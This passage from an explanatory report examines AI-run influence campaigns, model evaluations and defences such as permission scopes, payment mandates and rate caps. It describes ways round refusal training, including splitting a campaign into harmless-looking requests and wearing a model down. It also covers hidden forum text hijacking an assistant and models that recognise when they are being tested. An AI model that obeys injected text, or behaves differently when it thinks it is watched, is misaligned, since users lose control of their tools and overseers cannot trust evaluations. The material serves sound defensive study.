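| Support for eating insects | Raise it, in the same campaign | +0.132 |
| Trust in public institutions | Lower it, in a separate campaign | −0.336 |

In each campaign, about half the civilians interacted with a campaign account. The attack on public institutions had a larger effect partly because about 90% of the exposures that the software processed changed a civilian's score, compared with roughly 30% for the other two opinions. By the end of that campaign, 43% of the civilians' measured posts were about public institutions, compared with 4% about Russia and insects combined in the other campaign.

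Olejnik and colleagues also ran the software with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaigners to test whether it could operate at that size. The evidence on opinions comes from the smaller runs.

### Why simulated opinion is weak evidence about people

In IO Factory, a formula written by the researchers changes the civilians' scores, so the civilians don't change their minds in the ordinary sense. If the researchers add a thousand accounts that push one way, and the judge rates the posts as relevant and at all persuasive, the average score will probably move that way unless the civilians argue back. The size of the shift depends heavily on the update rate. Doubling that rate would make each post count twice as much, even if the campaign stayed the same.

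All three shifts were statistically significant, so they were unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. That doesn't make them more accurate as predictions about people, because running a thousand more pairs would only make the researchers more certain of what their formula does.

Another weakness is that Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, generated the campaign's material in the reported runs and apparently also judged how persuasive it was. A model may rate its own kind of writing more highly than a human reader would. The published formula also doesn't account for forgetting, so a civilian's score stays the same until another post changes it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, real participants' opinions drifted back over time.

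Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They want to compare the judge's ratings with people's and repeat the runs with different models. Orlando and colleagues likewise present their numbers as comparisons between versions of a simulation. In their study too, one model played everybody, so the ordinary users who took up the hashtag were copies of the model promoting it.

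Simulations are more convincing as tests of defences. Researchers, unlike platforms, know which accounts belong to the campaign, so they can measure what a detection method misses. They can also change one rule of the platform, such as how it recommends posts, and run the same campaign again. Olejnik and colleagues plan to add moderation and counter-campaigns to their simulation. A method that failed against simulated campaigners would probably fail against real ones too, but success would be weaker evidence that it works.

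### Anthropic's test of a whole campaign

A simulation shows what happens once agents are campaigning, but it doesn't directly measure how much of a campaign one model can run without help. Anthropic introduced a test of this in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model.

The model received an instruction from a hypothetical user and tools for simulated social media platforms. In one scenario, the user wanted a fake grassroots campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, the model had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture. The model faced moderation and opposition from other users. Anthropic checked the result against 70 success criteria for each scenario.

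Anthropic ran the test on helpful-only models, which are test versions trained less, or not at all, to refuse harmful requests. An ordinary version would have refused, so its score would not have measured its ability. A helpful-only score also roughly indicates what someone could do after getting around a model's refusals.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
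| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

The percentages are the average share of the 70 criteria that each model met, so Mythos Preview met about 42 criteria in the voter suppression scenario and about 29 in the other. Opus 4.6 was about five percentage points behind it on voter suppression.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not effectively manage a network of personas, coordinate delivery or carry out social engineering at scale. Outside evaluators reached consistent results. These findings are compatible with a score of 42 out of 70 criteria, because the parts of a campaign depend on one another. A model that writes excellent posts but loses its accounts in the first week may meet many criteria and still be unable to sustain a campaign.

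### The revised test

Anthropic had updated the test by the time it released Claude Opus 5 in July. It judged that even the helpful-only version of the model was still far from being able to run an operation by itself.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic described the updated test in their system card. The two scenarios are the same as before, but the model now has to run a campaign over several simulated weeks. It can create or acquire accounts, post, and track its results, while the simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can act. The three difficulty levels differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. Each model tries each scenario eight times per level, and Anthropic reports the median score at the hardest level, out of 32.

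| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The difference between 29.5 out of 32 (92%) and the 59.5% from April doesn't measure progress between the two models, because the tasks, the marking and the way of averaging had all changed. The models in this table took the same test, and Mythos 5.1 scored about five points more than Mythos 5 in each scenario, a large improvement on a 32-point scale.

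Anthropic compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, a model must run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

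Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold, and because Claude played the users the campaign targeted.

The use of simulated targets is a good reason to doubt that the model can manipulate people, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can run a campaign's operations, because opening accounts, recovering from bans and keeping a posting schedule for weeks don't depend on whether the audience is human. The near-perfect scores are hardly reassuring either, since a test that is too easy may hide further ability. The result looks like fairly strong evidence that the helpful-only model can do the operational part of Tier 2 on a mock platform.

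Real platforms could be much harder than the mock ones. Most of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its agents didn't work, and if the mock platforms are more forgiving than that, the scores overstate what a model could do on real ones. In the September table, Opus 5 is six points behind Mythos 5.1 on voter suppression and only 2.5 points behind on polarisation, although Anthropic had judged Opus 5 well short of autonomy two months earlier. Such close scores suggest that Anthropic's verdict on autonomy depends on which steps a model fails as well as on its total score.

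Anthropic is developing a new test that should reflect real conditions better. Including people will be hard, because those who agree to be manipulated are on guard, and testing people without their consent would put them in the same position as the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested came closest to providing the missing measurement, but it had to wait for one topic to come up, whereas a campaign agent could choose whom to approach and what to discuss.

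Claude is also hard to compare with its competitors, because Anthropic designed the influence test and reports results for its own models. Comparison is easier for prompt injection, because Gray Swan, a security company, worked with British and American government institutes and model developers on a shared set of attacks, which it runs against models from several companies. Olejnik and colleagues have called for benchmark scenarios with common definitions and reporting rules, which would make similar comparisons possible for influence campaigns.

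### What refusal training stops

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to be useful and to refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's April test, models with this further training scored far lower than those without it, near 0%, because they generally refused from the start. The trained versions of the models in the September table also refused.

The models in the simulations behaved differently. Orlando and colleagues told Llama that it was a state-sponsored operator in an orchestrated influence campaign, and it carried out the role. Their study wasn't designed to test refusals, and the two groups of researchers used different prompts, but the result suggests that a campaign operator with a suitable open-weight model may not need to remove any safeguards. The model does have to be capable enough, as smaller ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, often struggled to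 produce campaign material that fitted the context.

Hosted models may not behave the same way outside a test. The system card for Anthropic's November models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on influence campaigns. The card also covers models that realise they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card's finding that in 43% of transcripts from a general audit of the model's behaviour, signs of this awareness were connected to a choice the model made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1.

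A model that recognises a test might refuse more readily than it would with a real customer, or it might comply because it thinks the situation is pretend. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's direction or size. The audit did not specifically cover the influence scenarios, so it is a reason for caution about their near-zero scores but does not show that those scores are wrong.

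The other doubt is whether the test requests resemble real ones. Anthropic called both scenarios clear violations of its rules, and a model has little trouble recognising a request to suppress votes. Real operators often describe their work in milder terms, as the builders of the Malaysian platform did after Claude objected. The near-zero scores show that Claude won't accept an openly stated campaign, but they provide very little evidence about how it would handle one split into separate requests.

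In Anthropic's tests on elections, Mythos 5.1 declined nearly every harmful request that came in a single message. When the test continued over several messages, with attempts to wear the model down, it responded appropriately in 90% of conversations, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Other recent Claude models scored about the same.

Requests that disguised a harmful purpose often failed. When asked for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call about polling locations, Mythos 5.1 wrote about the scene but left out the call's script because it would work just as well in real life. In another conversation, a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing, but in its refusals it described how somebody could put such a list together. Anthropic acknowledged that the description might save an operator some effort.

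Refusal rates were lower when the model could act on a computer. Anthropic tested models on 112 harmful computer-use tasks without further safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 refused about 86% while Opus 5 refused about 94%. The tasks included surveillance and large-scale abuse as well as making and distributing harmful content, so only some resemble an influence operation. The results still suggest that near-total refusal of two blatant scenarios is a poor guide to how often a model would refuse in general.

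Small failure rates matter more when an operator can keep trying. If a model handles 90% of such conversations properly and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one improper answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. An improper answer may also be of little use, but an operator can discard the ones that don't work.

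Stricter refusals would help only up to a point, because many parts of a campaign are harmless by themselves. In the library example, the property developer might ask for a letter from a pensioner who is worried about council tax. A local newspaper columnist or a teacher preparing a class on persuasive writing could want the same letter. If the model refused all of them, it would let down many honest users, and the developer would spend perhaps ten minutes typing the letter instead. On Anthropic's single-message election test, Mythos 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests. The library volunteer needs the model to answer such requests, but this also means it will answer a request from the developer that looks like hers.

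The developer can't hand over the whole job. An agent that won't accept the goal of swaying the vote with forty invented residents can't plan towards it or rearrange the other residents when one is banned. The developer has to keep the plan, decide who posts what, and break the work into requests that make sense separately. Refusal training therefore limits a hosted agent's autonomy more than it limits the amount of text the agent will write. Agents appeal to operators because they save labour, and that saving comes largely from their autonomy.

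This advantage would shrink if a self-hosted model could do the planning and leave only the writing to a hosted one. Each request to the hosted model would then look ordinary, so better refusals would not help much. The provider would have to recognise the campaign from the series of requests, as Anthropic did with the repetitive batches from Bangladesh.

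## Permission scoping: what an assistant is allowed to touch

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for help. They needed a model with some power over other people's accounts, not one that would plan a campaign, and Meta had given its assistant a role in resetting passwords. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force on the last weekend of May.

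### What went wrong at Instagram

Meta built the assistant for people locked out of their accounts, who could ask it to email them a password reset link. The attackers requested links for other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses, and the system sent the links there. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the address matched the one on file.

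Others put more of the blame on the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as easy to trick. Under either explanation, the model could trigger a reset for someone who had not proved they owned the account. A more cautious model might have refused some attackers, but a check in ordinary code would have stopped every request with the wrong address, however persuasive. Meta promised to fix that check before relaunching the tool.

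*Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues for a stricter rule, under which chatbots like Meta's could not change sensitive account data unless the user had already logged in. Applied literally, that would rule out account recovery through the chatbot, since the people who need it can't log in. A narrower permission would let the chatbot send a reset link only to the address on file, and leave people who have also lost access to their email to trained staff.

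The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists the breach as beginning on 17 April and being discovered on 31 May, with 20,225 people affected. That number is an upper bound because Meta also counted resets that may have come from the real owners. The attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

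Politics may explain only a small part of this. The hackers also boasted of seizing short usernames that they valued at more than half a million dollars. Meta confirmed the White House takeover without explaining how it happened, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), so the evidence linking it to the assistant is the timing and the hackers' claims. Even so, a hijacked account comes with followers, which most of the operations in earlier sections struggled to attract. The White House account had not posted since 2017, and the hackers changed its biography to say, in Arabic, that the White House was under Shiite control, so they probably fooled few readers. FDD warned that subtler posts from a stolen account would be harder to spot.

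### How a service enforces a permission

Many online services handle permissions with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one piece of software act on a user's account at another. Suppose the library volunteer connects her assistant to the group's newsletter service:

1. The newsletter service shows her a page listing the permissions that the connector wants. Each named permission, such as "read statistics", is a scope.
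2. If she agrees, the service gives the connector an access token, a string of characters that represents those permissions on her account. She never hands over her password.
3. The connector attaches the token to every request it makes for the model.
4. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action. If any check fails, it returns an error.
5. She can revoke the token, which means cancelling it, without changing her password.

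The fourth step happens on the service's computers, outside the model, so a token with no scope for sending blocks the email even if someone completely fools the model. If the volunteer relies only on writing "never email the whole list" in her instructions, the model has to interpret the rule correctly and keep following it, even when someone argues against it.

Expiry matters partly because revocation can be slow. Some services check only a token's digital signature, not a central record, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If tokens last an hour, a cancelled one can be misused for at most another hour.

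Older credentials offer much less protection. Anyone who copies an API key or an ordinary access token can use it, and an API key often opens everything the API can do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, notes that people often leave both keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy requires the connector to prove with each request that it also holds a separate secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

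Permission scopes offer little protection when an agent works in a volunteer's logged-in browser, where it has all her access rights. NIST warned against letting an agent use a person's access this way because the agent can impersonate its user, and nobody can tell later which of them acted.

### Proposals for delegated authority

OAuth identifies the software calling a service, but does not necessarily show that an AI agent is choosing the actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding that information through three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can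 check whether the user has revoked it. A platform could then verify that an agent was acting for a particular person and that this person had authorised the action.

South and colleagues also distinguished limits on tasks ("publicise the meeting") from limits on resources ("this page, this mailing list"). They wanted to rely mainly on resource limits, because software can check which list an email is going to but can't easily check whether the email is part of publicising a meeting. The volunteer would describe in plain English what the assistant may touch, a language model would turn that into formal rules, and she would review them before they took effect. They acknowledged that the model could translate her description wrongly, that she might miss the mistake, and that an attacker could try to manipulate the model.

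*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that an organisation keep one record of what each staff member and agent may do. Before an important action, the system checks the record and issues a credential that works only once, so an assistant that is later fooled could not reuse it.

Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. In a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is planning a project to demonstrate working systems (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In September, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalised guidance on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token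 security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

NIST's project will concentrate on agents inside businesses and other large organisations, where the same people control the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, and said later phases might cover agents used by individuals. So the initial work won't address the property developer's forty invented residents, and may not help the library volunteer much.

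### Six rights in a library campaign

The Friends of the Library have a newsletter, a list of 2,000 supporters, a social media page and an advertising account. A connector might ask for full access to each, though the assistant's work there breaks down into rights that carry very different risks:

| Right | What the volunteer wants it for | What a hijacked assistant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
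| Read statistics | Seeing how many people opened each newsletter | Very little, if the figures are totals without names |
| Draft | Preparing the next newsletter | Leave a false draft that someone might send by mistake |
| Schedule | Queuing a finished newsletter | Queue a false one, which goes out later unless somebody notices |
| Send | Emailing supporters | Email everyone a false voting date at once |
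| Export contacts | Keeping a backup of the list | Give the whole list to an outsider |
| Change settings | Adding a new volunteer to the account | Add an attacker as an administrator and lock the group out |

Scheduling a newsletter is sending it with a delay, so a single permission scope accurately covers both. A service that separates them should let the assistant schedule only newsletters that a person has already approved.

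Suppose the volunteer grants full access with no expiry date, and the assistant emails all 2,000 supporters the false voting date hidden in the forum comment. The hidden text may also contain instructions to copy the supporter list to an outside address and add a new administrator. When the volunteer notices, she revokes the token and the assistant stops. But the emails have already arrived, the list has been copied, and the new administrator has a separate login that still works. The right to change settings is dangerous because it lets an intruder turn a temporary permission into a permanent one, much as control of password resets did at Instagram.

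Now suppose the assistant may only read totals and write drafts in the newsletter service, view results in the advertising account, and publish on the group's page until polling day. The assistant still follows the hidden text and tries to email the list, but the newsletter service returns an error, and the false date gets no further than a draft. The attacker can't obtain the supporter list, because the assistant never had it. The volunteer can still email only parents by selecting that group in the newsletter service, without showing the assistant their addresses.

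The assistant could still post the false date on the group's page, since it has permission to publish there. Scopes limit which actions an agent can take but don't check whether its posts are true. The volunteer could reduce this risk by using two agents, one that reads the forum but can't publish, and another that publishes from the group's calendar but never reads what strangers write. The first agent's notes might still contain the hidden instruction, however, so the group would want a person to approve anything the first agent passed to the second.

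### Harmless rights that combine badly

A permission that looks safe alone can become risky when the same agent holds another. If the assistant may look up supporters one at a time and may also reply on the public forum, it can leak their details in its replies, even though nobody gave it permission to export the list. Each service receives only an authorised request. Booth and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they asked how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has gathered from several places, and whether the user has a right to see the result. South and colleagues suggested a partial answer, which is to issue separate credentials for separate contexts, so that an agent working with supporters' records can't carry them into its public work.

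An agent can also combine its permissions to run a harmful campaign without any leak or hijacking. If it can read statistics, draft and publish, it can find out which invented story gets the most replies and then write more like it. The Bangladeshi operator's script needed little more than ordinary permission to upload videos.

### Why people grant too much

Narrow permissions take effort because the volunteer has to work out in advance what the assistant will need, and every mistake interrupts her with an error or another request for approval. Connecting several services also means several logins, which South and colleagues listed as a drawback of their own design. Some services may offer only full access or none. A connector can then hide the dangerous actions from the model, which helps against prompt injection, but anyone who steals the token can still use them.

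The underlying systems are also unfinished. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind a widely used login standard, told NIST that the identity systems expected to give agents fine-grained answers are "still maturing". Newer OAuth extensions allow a request as specific as "publish to this page until 3 November" instead of general permission to publish, but the volunteer benefits only if her newsletter service and her connector both support them.

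NIST concluded that, for consumers, the "secure path" will also need to be the "easy path", or people will go on sharing passwords with their agents. That puts much of the responsibility on whoever designs the connector. A careless user will probably click "allow" even if the first screen requests access to everything. She gets reasonable protection if the connector starts with permission to read and draft, and requests more only when a task requires it.

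### Permissions the campaign operator can't grant

The property developer has none of these difficulties, because the developer controls all forty accounts and can approve each consent request. If the tokens only allowed each invented resident to post and reply, they would protect the developer's agents from hijacking by a rival, but the developer could still use those posts and replies to mislead the town.

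An account holder's consent is often not enough for an app to publish. Many platforms also require developers to register their software before it can use the official programming interface, and to apply separately for more powerful rights. The platform may ask who the developer is and why the app needs to publish on other people's behalf, and it can reject the application. In 2020, for example, YouTube began locking uploads from new developer projects as private until the projects passed an audit. The developer of the forty residents can consent on behalf of every account and still lack the right to publish.

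The platform's own computers check these permissions, so they bind a campaign operator whether the agent uses Claude or an open-weight model on an office computer, and whether or not its training would lead it to refuse. Registration also produces evidence that links accounts. If the forty residents all post through one app, the platform can see that they share it, just as a shared identifier tied together the websites in the French agency's network. The platform can then cancel the app's access, cutting off all forty at once.

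Review is limited because the platform has to rely largely on the applicant's description of the app. A company that schedules posts for honest clients needs the same permissions as one that runs fake residents. The Malaysian platform's builders already described their product as a defence against disinformation, so a reviewer might well have approved it. Review probably does more to identify the people responsible and speed up removal than to keep deceptive operators out.

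The larger gap is that operators can bypass the official interface and have an agent use the ordinary website, where its activity looks like a person clicking. NIST acknowledged that services may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human, especially when the agent has a person's login. The platform then has to fall back on behaviour and shared devices, the evidence Meta used to find influence networks. Using the website is slower and tends to break when the site changes, so closing the official route still hinders operators.

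Strict review can also push honest users to bypass permission scopes. If approval takes weeks and the library vote is in nine days, the volunteer may let her assistant use her own login and lose the protections that scopes would have given her. A platform could avoid this by offering small groups a limited permission without a long review. The permission might let an assistant publish on one page until a fixed date, with its posts labeled as automated. South and colleagues argued for admitting agents in this controlled way, provided that each one is linked to a verified person. The volunteer could meet that condition in a few minutes, but the developer would need forty real people willing to put their names to the accounts, or forty stolen identities good enough to pass verification.

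## Spending limits and caps on volume

An assistant with permission to buy adverts for a library might spend $40 or $4,000. A separate cap can limit how much money an agent commits, how many messages it sends or how many people it contacts, without anyone having to judge what the messages claim.

### How an agent buys an advert

Meta sells adverts on Facebook and Instagram by auction. Each time a user's feed has room for one, software compares the offers of advertisers who want to reach that user. Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Ads CLI*, presented a tool that lets an agent take part by typing short commands. In the library campaign, the assistant would have five things to settle:

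1. **Objective:** the result Meta should aim for, such as visits to the group's page about the vote.
2. **Audience:** adults within five miles of the building.
3. **Bid:** how much the group offers in each auction.
4. **Budget:** the most the campaign should spend in a day.
5. **Launch:** the assistant attaches a picture and some text, then switches the campaign from "paused" to "active".

The agent can also upload a hashed list of supporters, which Meta matches to its users, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of similar people. The Malaysian platform apparently lacked targeting this precise.

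### What the official connectors allow

Meta, Google and X all offer connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside tools.

| Connector | What an agent can do | How new campaigns start |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Create, edit, activate and delete campaigns, build audiences, read results | Paused |
| Google | Read results, budgets and account details | It can't create any |
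| X | Create, edit and activate campaigns, read results | Paused |

Any developer with a registered Meta app has been able to use Meta's connector since July 2026, according to *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026). Agencies that manage other businesses' data must also submit the app for review.

A paused campaign costs nothing, but an agent may be able to activate it. Meta's *Ad creation and management*, the official list of the connector's tools, includes a tool that activates a campaign and "starts spending budget". Meta leaves it to the AI client, the app in which the user talks to the agent, to ask for confirmation first. If the client doesn't ask, the agent can create a campaign and launch it moments later. Holstein and colleagues described settings that suppress every confirmation prompt so that their tool can run unattended. X also gives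 agents a separate activation tool, but a user can withhold it by granting only read access.

Account owners can get firmer protection from Meta's own rules. Levitan and Patel explained that an owner can let an agent read results but not change budgets, campaigns or adverts. An owner can also start with an "approval-required" setting and relax it later.

Google describes its connector as read-only in the current release. This restriction comes from the connector's short list of tools, because the permission users grant is the general one for Google Ads, which also covers making changes. Google separately offers programmers an assistant that writes scripts for changing campaigns, so an agent that can run code may be able to make changes that the connector can't.

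### Where to put the limit

The daily budget is a poor safeguard because an agent that can edit a campaign can also raise its budget. According to Meta's *Best Practices*, changing an advert's picture or audience sends it back for review, but changing its budget or bid does not. A hijacked assistant could therefore raise the budget from $50 a day to $5,000 without another review.

Telling the assistant never to spend more than $40 is weaker still, since it works only if the model obeys. Elevarus, a marketing agency, wrote that such instructions "aren't guardrails" but "suggestions". A real limit must be enforced by a system that the model can't override, and there are at least three candidates.

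The advertising account is the simplest to limit. Meta lets an owner cap the account's total spending, and none of the tools Meta lists for creating and managing adverts changes that cap. The volunteer could set the cap at $100 and leave it there until polling day.

A limit set on a payment card applies across every platform where the group uses the card. But advertising companies often charge after the adverts have run, so the bank may refuse a payment that the group already owes.

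The third is a payment mandate, a digital document the user signs to limit what an agent may buy. Other companies check each purchase against it.

### What a signed mandate covers

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed proposal for such mandates. Google has handed further work on it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user won't be there when that happens, so the purchase works like this:

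1. The agent drafts the limits. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint or similar proof.
2. The user's approval produces two signed mandates. The checkout mandate can restrict the merchants and items, and the payment mandate can restrict the amount, the total budget, the payees and the card. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
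3. The agent finds tickets and the merchant signs the exact order. The agent then signs its own approval of that order.
4. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that it satisfies the user's limits on merchants and items. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.

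AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all of this checking. Suppose the volunteer signs a mandate that allows payments only to Meta, up to $40 each and $100 in total. If hidden text on the forum leads her assistant to attempt a $400 payment, the company supplying the card details refuses, however persuasive the text was.

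The scheme is harder to apply to advertising than to something with a set price, such as a concert ticket, because an advertiser sets a budget and learns what it bought from the results of thousands of small auctions. AP2 leaves the contents of an order open, so a platform could sell "$40 of advertising" as one item. But Meta's current instructions for its connector require a login or an access token and don't mention a mandate, so for now the volunteer has to rely on the account's cap.

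AP2 also sets no limits on a message's purpose. The limits in its *Payment Mandate* cover money and payees, and those in its checkout mandate cover merchants and items. None of them covers what an advert claims or whether its sponsor is hidden. Developers can define new limits, so one might require the exact text that the user approved. That would stop a hijacker from swapping in a false voting date, but it would not stop the property developer, who would approve forty false testimonials and sign for each one.

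### Fifty dollars a day, forty times over

Advertisers usually compare prices by the cost of a thousand views. If that cost is $10, a budget of $50 a day buys 50 ÷ 10 × 1,000 = 5,000 views. Over the nine days before the library vote, the group would spend $450 on 45,000 views. In a town of 10,000 people, that is an average of 4.5 views each, though some residents would see the advert far more often and others never.

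Suppose the platform caps every advertising account at $50 a day and the developer has one account for each invented resident. Each account stays within its cap, but together they can spend $2,000 a day on 200,000 views. Lowering the cap to $5 would still leave the developer 20,000 views a day, but it would limit the volunteer, who has a single honest account, to 500.

Dakota, a payment company, deals with a similar problem in its rules for agents. If each payee has a separate limit, every added payee raises the total an agent can spend, so Dakota requires an overall ceiling before the agent's list of payees can grow. An advertising platform could set a ceiling across all of one advertiser's accounts, but it would first have to know which accounts belong to that advertiser. A shared payment card would reveal the connection. Without one, the platform would have to rely on the behavioural and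 technical evidence it uses to find fake accounts.

### What the networks in Meta's report spent

Meta's August 2026 report gives advertising figures for five of the deceptive networks the company removed, so we can consider what a spending limit would have achieved.

| Network | Spending on adverts | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Israel-based, with automated commenters | About $100 | 248,000 on Instagram, 32,500 on Facebook |
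| Russian, aimed at Hungary | About $1,400 | 15,200 on Facebook |
| International Burke Institute, run from Russia | About $6,400 | About 200 on Instagram, 200 on Facebook |
| Based in France and Spain, probably working for Russians | About $21,400 | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram |
| Russian, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | About $27,600 | 64,600 on Facebook |

A lifetime spending limit of $1,000 per network would have constrained four of the five networks, but not the one with the most followers. The Israel-based network relied on automated comments instead of adverts. The people behind the fake think tank spent at least $16 per follower.

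Follower counts are a crude measure of persuasion, however. Some followers may be fake, and real ones may ignore every post, while an advert can reach people who never follow the account. At the assumed $10 per thousand views, $6,400 would have bought 640,000, but Meta did not report how many people saw the adverts or what those people thought of them. The figures therefore show that a network can gain a large following without a large advertising budget, but not which network persuaded more people.

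The network in France and Spain is the best argument for a spending limit. It first paid for patriotic adverts with no political content, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising, and used them to attract a real audience. It then put political posts in those people's feeds for free. A low limit might have kept that audience small, but only if it had applied before the followers arrived.

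### The price of bought engagement

Operators can also buy engagement from third-party sellers. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested this market for the research centre NATO StratCom COE. Between September and November 2025, they ordered likes, comments, views, shares and followers for 126 non-political posts of their own, and traced the orders to about 30,000 fake accounts. They then monitored what the platforms removed.

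| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Bought engagement gone after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 30% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 17% or 32% |

The table has two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gave both. They also wrote in their summary that X had removed about half of the fake accounts, but reported 82% in their detailed results.

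Platforms are getting better at countering fake engagement. On average they removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in the previous round, and sellers took longer to deliver. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments up.

The prices are so low that a spending limit would hardly affect this trade. Ten euros bought 156,000 fake views on X. The buyer pays the seller, often in cryptocurrency, so the money never passes through an advertising account where the platform could cap it.

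The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's services, TikTok and YouTube, and set up a standard fake account on X to run adverts. The adverts cost €130 and drew 206,234 views, or about €0.63 per thousand, less than a tenth of the $10 assumed above. At that rate, €50 buys roughly 79,000 views, though adverts aimed at a single town would probably cost more. The views produced only 200 likes. Still, the test shows that an operator can buy the extra accounts needed to get round a cap on each one, and that even a small budget can buy many views.

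### Capping messages, recipients and new accounts

Because so much reach is free or nearly free, platforms and careful users also need to limit activity. A rate limit caps how many times an account or program may do something in a given period. When one advertising account makes too many requests, Meta already returns an error and tells the software to wait.

Users can place similar limits between their agent and a service. PolicyLayer's *Meta Ads MCP* describes a commercial gateway that checks an agent's requests before they reach an unofficial Meta connector. The company suggests allowing an agent to duplicate at most 30 adverts an hour, in case it gets stuck in a loop. That would prevent thousands of copies, but it would still allow 720 a day, far more than a library group would want.

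A cap on recipients may protect the volunteer better than a cap on messages, because a single newsletter can go to everybody. If her assistant can email no more than 50 people an hour, it can still write to the thirty lapsed members. If hidden text makes it send the false voting date and she notices after two hours, about 100 people will have received it instead of all 2,000 supporters. The real newsletter would also exceed the cap, so she would have to send it herself or approve an exception.

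Platforms could limit first contact more strictly than replies. A limit of 20 new contacts a day wouldn't interrupt anyone's existing conversations, but it would slow down a program that writes to strangers. It would do little against an operation like the impersonation of the Iranian activist, whose contacts already knew him.

A campaign operator can get around all these limits, as with the $50 budget, by using more accounts, because each cap applies to a single account. If each of the forty invented residents can make 20 first contacts a day, together they could write to 800 people a day and reach 7,200 of the town's 10,000 before the vote. With 400 accounts, the operator could contact the whole town in two days.

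The number of accounts is therefore the most important thing to limit, and accounts are currently cheap. At the price in the NATO study, replacing all 1,044 Instagram accounts in the Israel-based network would cost about €8. IntelEye found that many bought accounts don't work, so the true cost would be higher, but it would still be unlikely to deter a firm with paying clients.

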